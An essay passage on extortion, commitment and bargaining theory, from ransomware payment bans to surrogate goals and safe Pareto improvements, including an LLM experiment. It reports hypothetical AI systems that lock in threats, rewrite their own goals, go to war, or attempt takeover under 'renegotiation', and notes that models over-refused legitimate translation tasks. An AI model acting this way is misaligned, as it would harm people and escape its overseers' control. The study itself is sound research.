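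Critics of the ban say much the same about ransomware. In RUSI's *Businesses banned from paying hackers' ransoms to target cybercrime* (2025), Jamie MacColl of the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence think tank, argued that most cybercriminals attack whatever they can get into and won't adjust to a limited British ban, and that it would probably take a full ban to get their attention. Help Net Security describes a 2025 RUSI workshop where participants pointed out that British victims are probably less than a tenth of the world total.

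The figures above support them. Suppose that the organisations covered by the ban are 3% of a gang's victims, and that 28% of victims everywhere now pay. If the covered organisations stop paying, the gang's average profit falls only from $22,280 to about $21,430. Checking every victim and skipping the covered ones would save the gang $6,000 on 3% of its attacks, an average of $180 per victim, so it will check only if each check costs less than that.

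But the check may take little effort. Zhang and colleagues cite an analysis of the Conti gang, which found that attackers often used public information about a victim's finances to set their demands. A gang that does this will already know whether its victim is a British hospital, and will leave the hospital alone if it believes the ban works. With these costs, attacking is still profitable if hospitals pay more than about 6% of the time, so occasional secret payments could undo the deterrence for all hospitals.

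Other critics expect gangs to switch to organisations that the ban doesn't cover. A guest commentary for RUSI gives the example of a local grocer who can't process card payments after an attack and is much less able to cope than a large infrastructure operator. This objection conflicts with MacColl's, because a gang that doesn't notice the ban won't change its targets in response, and a gang that does change them has stopped attacking hospitals. There are many gangs, so both may happen to some extent, but a ban that deters few attacks can't divert many.

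Diverting attacks from hospitals to shops could still be worthwhile if an attack on a hospital does far more harm, but not if protecting one hospital meant attacks on many small firms. Extending the payment ban to every company would stop gangs from switching to other victims in Britain, but the government considers this disproportionate, according to Eastern Eye's *UK plans ransomware payment ban for hospitals, schools and councils*. Gangs could also switch to victims abroad.

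Governments that refuse to pay kidnappers face the same two questions. If kidnappers choose victims by nationality, a government's refusal can protect its citizens, perhaps by making other travellers more attractive targets. If kidnappers seize travellers without knowing their nationality, the refusal protects the country's citizens only by making kidnapping less profitable overall, and a small country's refusal will hardly do that. Counting kidnappings before and after one government changes its policy can't separate these effects unless the count also includes citizens of other countries.

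## Threats that are carried out when both sides commit

A government that refuses to pay kidnappers hopes they will look for other victims. The kidnappers could respond with a policy of their own, such as killing every hostage whose government refuses to pay, whatever that government has announced. If neither side gives way, the hostage dies and the kidnappers get nothing.

The researcher Tobias Baumann uses a simpler example in *Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats*. Alice and Bob each own $10,000 and care only about money. Alice can press a button that destroys everything Bob has, but pressing it costs her $500. She threatens to press it unless he sends her $1,000. Baumann suggests that extortion works well only if three ratios all favour the extorter.

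| Ratio | In the example | Favours Alice if |
|---|---|---|
| Alice's gain if Bob pays ÷ her cost of carrying out the threat | 1,000 ÷ 500 = 2 | above 1 |
| Bob's loss from paying ÷ his extra loss if he refuses and she presses the button | 1,000 ÷ 9,000 = 0.11 | below 1 |
| Harm to Bob ÷ cost to Alice | 10,000 ÷ 500 = 20 | above 1 |

Baumann offers these conditions as rules of thumb, but the first two can be restated in terms of probabilities. If Alice is bound to press the button when Bob refuses, her threat is profitable on average when the chance that he pays is above 500/1,500, or one third. This threshold is below 50% whenever the first ratio is above 1. Bob does better by paying if the chance that she would press the button is above 1,000/10,000, or 10%, and this threshold is below 50% whenever the second ratio is below 1. If Alice receives exactly what Bob pays, the third condition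 follows from the first two, which require her demand to be more than the $500 it costs her to press the button and less than half of the $10,000 he stands to lose.

Bob can change the ratios by preparing a counterthreat. *Factors of extortion scenarios*, also by Baumann, gives him a button that destroys $2,000 of Alice's money at a cost of $1,000 to himself. If he is certain to press it after she presses hers, carrying out her threat costs her $2,500 instead of $500. The first ratio falls from 2 to 0.4, and she now needs a 71% chance that he will pay.

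The ratios don't determine whether Alice would press the button. Like the racketeer, she gains nothing by carrying out her threat after a refusal, so if she follows CDT and has no reputation to protect, she will press it only if she has committed to doing so. If she has, and Bob is sure to respond to her commitment by paying, it doesn't matter how much carrying out the threat would harm her. *The Blackmail Equation* describes a baron who threatens to reveal his affair with a countess, which would ruin him too. He could also threaten to burn down his own palace, since she will pay and he will never have to do it.

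### Two commitments that collide

The baron's plan fails if the countess has already committed to refusing. Suppose Bob has committed never to pay, as the British ban will require of hospitals. The table shows what Alice and Bob gain or lose under different policies, with Alice's result first.

| Alice's policy | Bob pays when threatened | Bob never pays |
|---|---|---|
| Threaten nobody | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
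| Threaten only people who would pay | +$1,000, −$1,000 | 0, 0 |
| Threaten everybody and punish every refusal | +$1,000, −$1,000 | −$500, −$10,000 |

Refusal protects Bob from an Alice who predicts his answer and acts on that prediction, as in mechanical blackmail, but not from an Alice who has bound herself to punish refusal whatever his policy is. When he refuses, she presses the button, and together they lose $10,500.

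This can happen even if neither of them is foolish. Suppose Bob thinks that 5% of extorters punish every refusal and the rest threaten only people who would pay. Refusing then costs him $500 on average and paying costs him $1,000, so he commits to refusing. Suppose Alice can't tell who would refuse, but thinks that half of people would. Threatening everybody gains her $250 per person on average, so she commits to that. Both policies can easily make sense at once, because refusing is better for Bob as long as fewer than 10% of extorters punish every refusal, and threatening everybody is profitable for Alice as long as fewer than two thirds of people refuse.

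DiGiovanni (2023) explains in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* that a strategy can be the best bet given what an agent believes and still lead to an outcome that is worse for everyone. Intelligent agents can therefore end up in conflict even though it is wasteful and they would prefer a deal.

### The race to commit first

Alice wants Bob to learn of her commitment before he chooses his policy, and Bob wants the reverse. In *The "Commitment Races" problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) compares this to the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head straight for each other and each wants the other to swerve. The first driver to throw out her steering wheel wins, because the other can see that she can no longer turn. If both throw out their wheels at the same moment, they crash.

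Kokotajlo considers agents that choose only by the expected consequences of their acts and ignore how their choices came about. Such agents give in to credible threats, and they also threaten anyone who is likely to give in. An agent counts as first if it settles its own policy before it learns or works out what the other has committed to, even if the other committed earlier. Thinking longer about its rivals can therefore hurt an agent, because it may discover a commitment and give in to it. This gives the agent a reason to commit while it still knows very little.

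In Kokotajlo's example, two AI systems each resolve early on to punish bullies severely. One defines bullying as demanding more than the Nash bargaining solution, a standard formula for dividing gains, would give. The other uses another standard formula, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. Many years later they meet, each regards the other's demand as bullying, and they go to war.

The *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2026) describes a case that involves no misunderstanding about fairness. Two AI systems can each bind a successor to demand 60% of some resource, but each needs time to verify what the other has done. Both may lock in the demand before either finds out about the other's, and the two demands can't both be met. A system could promise to drop its demand if the other has made an incompatible one, but it might decide against this because it expects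 others to exploit the promise by demanding more.

Bob could try to avoid the race by committing to ignore Alice's commitment, announcing that he will refuse even people who have bound themselves to punish him. Alice could then announce that she will punish even people who have announced that. Each can keep adding layers of commitment for the same reason. If Bob and Alice are computer programs, and each tries to run the other before deciding, neither program ever finishes. If only one program checks what the other will do and adapts to it, the other gets its way.

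*Factors of extortion scenarios* likewise finds no obvious solution when both sides can predict each other perfectly. Alice might leave Bob alone because she foresees that he will refuse, or Bob might pay Alice because he foresees that she will press the button. If only one side can predict the other, the worse predictor may have the advantage. For example, an AI system that can foresee everything a person does will know about her commitments, but the system's commitments can't influence her if she can't verify them.

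Defenders of refusal can still point to some asymmetries. Threats stop if everybody is known to refuse, so refusal is a natural rule for potential victims to settle on without discussing it. Most people also expect to lose more from extortion than they could gain by practising it, so they have a reason to punish extorters. Baumann thinks that retaliation, including prosecution, may be one of the main reasons extortion is fairly rare. But Bob has more to fear from a collision, because he would lose twenty times as much as Alice. These considerations affect how many unconditional extorters Bob should expect, but they don't guarantee that the share is below 10%.

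People are also bad at committing themselves, which limits the danger. As a toddler, a friend of Kokotajlo's used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, but she couldn't make the threat believable. Committing might be much easier for software. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) describes an AI system that rewrites its own goals so that it would hate giving in to blackmail, and lets potential blackmailers see the change. This gives it something like Donald's pride in the story about Stormy. But an extorter could use the same method to give herself a strong dislike of leaving threats unfulfilled. Miller and colleagues add that such systems may care less about their reputations, because one that has broken its word can rewrite itself to become trustworthy again.

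### What updateless decision theory settles

UDT removes one reason to commit quickly, since a UDT agent doesn't have to bind itself before a threat arrives. The open-minded version can adopt a better policy that it hadn't thought of earlier. DiGiovanni accepts that this might prevent careless commitments, provided that the agent can convince others that it is updateless. For example, it could have prevented the war between the two systems if they fought only because one had never heard of the other's idea of fairness.

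But two UDT agents can still end up in a conflict where the threat is carried out. Neither lets its demand depend on the other's, because adapting to high demands encourages them. This returns them to a game of Chicken with simultaneous moves, in which each dares if it initially thought the other likely enough to swerve. With the figures above, a UDT Bob refuses if he initially thought that fewer than 10% of extorters were unconditional, and a UDT Alice threatens everybody if she initially thought that fewer than two thirds of people would refuse. UDT specifies what each should do given those initial beliefs, but not what the beliefs should be, a gap that Soto also identified.

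The theory is more helpful if Alice and Bob reason so similarly that each can treat the other's choice as a version of its own. Suppose an agent chooses a policy for both roles before it knows which one it will have. Punishing every refusal as Alice and refusing as Bob would cost it $5,250 on average. Threatening as Alice and paying as Bob would average zero, the same as never threatening anyone, and any risk that both sides commit makes it worse. *Factors of extortion scenarios* suggests that such an agent might therefore never practise extortion, even when it finds itself in a position to profit from it. A UDT agent uses the same reasoning when it pays in counterfactual mugging.

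DiGiovanni doubts that real agents would be similar enough. Two agents may both follow UDT but describe the situation differently, or pay attention to different evidence about each other, so that neither one's choice determines the other's. The same doubt applies to Yudkowsky's rule of refusing unfair offers at random. The rule discourages unfair offers from a proposer who responds to it, but a proposer who has already committed to demanding 9 of the $10 will still lose about 45% of the deals, and the responder will lose her share of those deals too.

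### Giving the victim a harmless thing to care about

Another approach accepts that some threats will be carried out and tries to make them harmless. Baumann proposed it in 2017 and called it surrogate goals. Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, give the example of Bob, who has handed some of his business decisions to an AI agent. Alice threatens to spend $100 on adverts attacking Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. Suppose Bob has already made his agent mind Alice burning $100 of her own money exactly as much as it minds her spending $100 on the adverts. Alice can now threaten to burn the money instead, and the agent is just as likely to give in. If it refuses and she carries out her threat, Bob loses nothing.

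The same method works for Alice's button. Suppose Bob's agent gives in to her $1,000 demand 60% of the time, and she always carries out her threat when it refuses. The substitute threat is to burn $500, which is what pressing the button costs her.

| Alice's threat | Alice's average gain | Bob's average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Press the button | $400 | $4,600 |
| Burn $500 of her own money | $400 | $600 |

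Alice loses nothing by switching, because the substitute costs her the same and succeeds equally often. If Bob committed to refusing, she would lose her chance of getting $1,000, so she would have a reason to resist with a commitment of her own. She has no such reason to resist a surrogate goal. Bob also doesn't have to estimate how likely she was to threaten him, as he would if he offered her a fixed sum not to. But Alice still extorts him, and his agent pays as often as before.

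The arrangement depends on Alice believing that the agent will treat a burnt $500 like a pressed button, and Bob is tempted to cheat. Since refusing no longer hurts him, he might want the agent to give in only 30% of the time. Alice would then lose $50 on average by threatening to burn money, so if she suspects this, she will go back to threatening to press the button.

Even if Alice trusts Bob's agent, she has no reason to prefer the substitute threat. Bob could give her one by making his agent slightly less willing to give in to the original threat. But as Oesterheld and colleagues point out, if Alice doesn't notice the surrogate goal, the agent will then handle real threats differently from how Bob would have wanted. Alternatively, he could choose a substitute that is slightly cheaper for her to carry out, such as burning $490. It shouldn't be much cheaper, or it will attract people who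 would otherwise not have threatened him. The comparison also has to include consequences other than the money lost. Destroying someone's savings may lead to prison, while burning your own banknotes may not, so Alice might have to burn a good deal more than $500 for the two threats to be equally bad for her to carry out.

### Safe Pareto improvements

Surrogate goals are one example of a broader idea. Economists call a change a Pareto improvement if it leaves nobody worse off and somebody better off. A safe Pareto improvement is a change in how agents bargain that has this effect whatever strategies they would originally have used. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) treats each agent's strategy as a program and the improvement as a function f that replaces the programs. If p stands for the original programs and uᵢ for the utility of player i,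 the requirement is

uᵢ(f(p)) ≥ uᵢ(p) for every player i and every p.

The change is called "safe" because it is good for both Alice and Bob for every value of p. They can see this even if they disagree about who would have backed down.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, show how this can work in a version of Chicken. Each player can dare or swerve, and the second can also concede, which gives the first player 8 and the second 0. The second player always does better by swerving, so nobody expects her to concede. Before playing, they agree that each will write "dare" or "swerve" on a piece of paper, and that their moves will depend on what they wrote.

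| What the players write | Payoffs in the original game | Payoffs under the agreement | What they actually do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both "dare" | −9, −9 | −2, −2 | Both dare with probability 5/12, otherwise both swerve |
| First "dare", second "swerve" | 5, 1 | 5, 3 | Second concedes, first pays her 3 |
| First "swerve", second "dare" | 1, 5 | 3, 5 | Second concedes, first pays her 5 |
| Both "swerve" | 3, 3 | 4, 4 | Second concedes, first pays her 4 |

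Every payoff under the agreement is half the original payoff plus 2.5. This makes a crash much less painful, but it also shrinks the reward for daring in proportion. With or without the agreement, a player should dare only if the chance that the other swerves is above 5/6. The agreement therefore gives the players no reason to become bolder or more timid, and neither ends up worse off, whatever they would have done without it.

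The agreement relies on the otherwise useless option of conceding, which produces a total of 8 for the players to share. In ordinary Chicken with the same payoffs, every outcome except a crash gives them a total of 6, which leaves nothing extra to share. Sauerberg and Oesterheld suggest that the players could instead sell a contract to an outsider. Under the contract, the players never crash, but if both write "dare", each accepts a payoff of −9 and the outsider collects the 24 units saved. If each dares one time in six, the contract is worth 24/36, or two thirds of a unit, and the players split the price. They gain without having to agree on how likely a crash was, because only the buyer has to estimate that.

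Safe Pareto improvements don't exist in every game. Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 50,000 random two-player games of each size from three to nine actions per player, and found that letting players burn or transfer utility made improvements substantially more common and more valuable than under earlier methods. Transfers helped most.

Agents can also agree on what to do if bargaining fails, an approach known as renegotiation. In an example from the Center on Long-Term Risk, one AI system demands 50% of the influence over a successor and another demands 80%. Since these demands are incompatible, the second system would trigger a doomsday device. Under renegotiation, they make the same demands, but when the demands conflict, each system attempts a takeover without the device. This outcome is still bad, but it is better for both systems than triggering the device.

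### An experiment with language models

Building an agent that cares equally about two things is harder than stipulating one. Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether they could build one using language models. They used GPT-4 to write 101 scenarios, then checked and corrected them by hand. In one scenario, a fraudulent company threatens to spread damaging rumours about a restaurant owner unless he buys a listing in its directory. In the substitute version, the company threatens instead to burn as much of its own money as spreading the rumours would have cost. A third version contains a pointless threat, such as spending the money on pineapple pizzas.

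The models included GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, all several generations old when the paper appeared in April 2026. The researchers first had to adjust the models' instructions, because some models never gave in to any threat, which would have made the test trivial, and even strong ones often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones. They then sampled 20 answers for each scenario to estimate how often a model would give in.

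They then compared four ways of giving a model the surrogate goal:

- a prompt that explains the idea and tells the model to adopt it
- fine-tuning, which means training the model further on examples of the desired answers
- a three-step procedure, in which the model detects a substitute threat, translates it into the corresponding ordinary threat, and then responds to the translation
- the same three steps with a model fine-tuned to do the translating.

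Each of the three steps takes place in a separate conversation, so the model that decides whether to give in sees only an ordinary threat and can't reason that burning money would do its user no harm.

The main test was whether a model gave in to the substitute threat as often as it had originally given in to the ordinary one. The researchers also wrote 1,216 scenarios in which money might burn without anyone making a threat, to check that the models hadn't become more inclined to save money from burning in general. The last column gives the approximate change in how often the models acted to save the money in these scenarios.

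| Method | Match between substitute and ordinary threats | Change when there was no threat |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt, no written reasoning | Much worse than the other methods | More than 10 percentage points |
| Prompt, with written reasoning | Much worse than the other methods | A little over 5 points |
| Fine-tuning | Best | About 9 points |
| Three steps | Close second | At most 1–5 points, depending on the model |

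The ranking on the main test was the same for all the models. Fine-tuning and the three-step procedure left responses to ordinary threats essentially unchanged, whereas the simple prompt altered them. Those two methods also had at most a very small effect on tests of general knowledge, mathematics and programming. The simple prompt made Claude 3 Opus do much worse on such tests, mostly because the model refused to answer more often, but had no such effect on GPT-4. The researchers favour the three-step procedure because it had the fewest side effects. But it worked badly with GPT-3.5, which refused to translate so many threats that only 55 of the 101 scenarios produced usable results.

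These results show that a model can treat two kinds of threat alike when it has only two possible answers and each substitute has an obvious counterpart. Real threats often don't meet these conditions. For example, Bob's agent might respond to hostile adverts by running favourable ones, but it isn't clear what the equivalent response to a bonfire would be. The experiment also had no Alice who had to decide whether to trust the agent. The researchers suggest measuring how much other agents extract with each kind of threat in future work.

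### Reasons not to agree

The Center on Long-Term Risk expects advanced AI systems to use safe Pareto improvements by default, but worries that the systems or their developers might rule these improvements out by mistake. For example, developers might forbid a system to change its goals without human approval. If a war then killed everyone who could give approval, the system could not adopt a surrogate goal. The center plans to test current models for decisions and reasoning that would rule out safe Pareto improvements, study how this could happen, and explain the danger to AI companies. It also wants to prepare for AI systems to do some of the research, though it has found that current models mostly reason poorly about the subject.

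Its agenda also discusses why agents might turn down an improvement that would benefit them. Several improvements are usually available, and each side may hold out for the one it likes best, which recreates the original bargaining problem on a smaller scale. Sauerberg and Oesterheld found that this problem tends to be harder when the players can make payments, because payments let one player gain at the other's expense. Renegotiation can partly solve it. Under certain assumptions about their beliefs, all the agents can prefer a form of renegotiation that leaves none of them worse off than if they had fully conceded to the others' demands.

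Agents may also demand more because conflict has become less harmful, much as insured people may take less care. DiGiovanni imagines a well-meaning AI system called Friendly and a hostile one called Clippy. Clippy expects Friendly to back down in an ordinary confrontation. It therefore rejects a procedure that would prevent the worst conflicts, since Friendly would then risk less by being stubborn. Friendly could promise to demand no more than it would have without the procedure, but Clippy would have to verify how Friendly would have behaved in a situation that never happened.

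For this reason, Bob may have to adopt his surrogate goal before anyone decides how firmly his agent will bargain. If he makes that decision himself, knowing he will be protected, he loses nothing by making the agent stubborn. If the agent decides after adopting the goal, it has a stake in the outcome because it cares about the burnt money. The centre hasn't settled how strict the requirement should be. The other side might insist only that an agent's demands don't depend on whether the other side takes part, or also that they don't depend on whether the agent expected it to.

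Oesterheld has raised a more basic objection, that showing an option improves on the default doesn't show that an agent should choose it over all others. In the example with the button, a surrogate goal cuts Bob's average loss from $4,600 to $600. But if he can make a surrogate goal credible, he can perhaps make a refusal policy credible too. If 5% of extorters punish every refusal and the rest leave refusers alone, refusing costs him only $500 on average. He might also do both, by having his agent refuse every threat while still treating a burnt $490 like a pressed button. An unconditional extorter who took this into account when choosing her threat would save $10 by burning the money, and Bob would lose nothing. But she might instead see that the money was wasted either way, and press the button out of spite.
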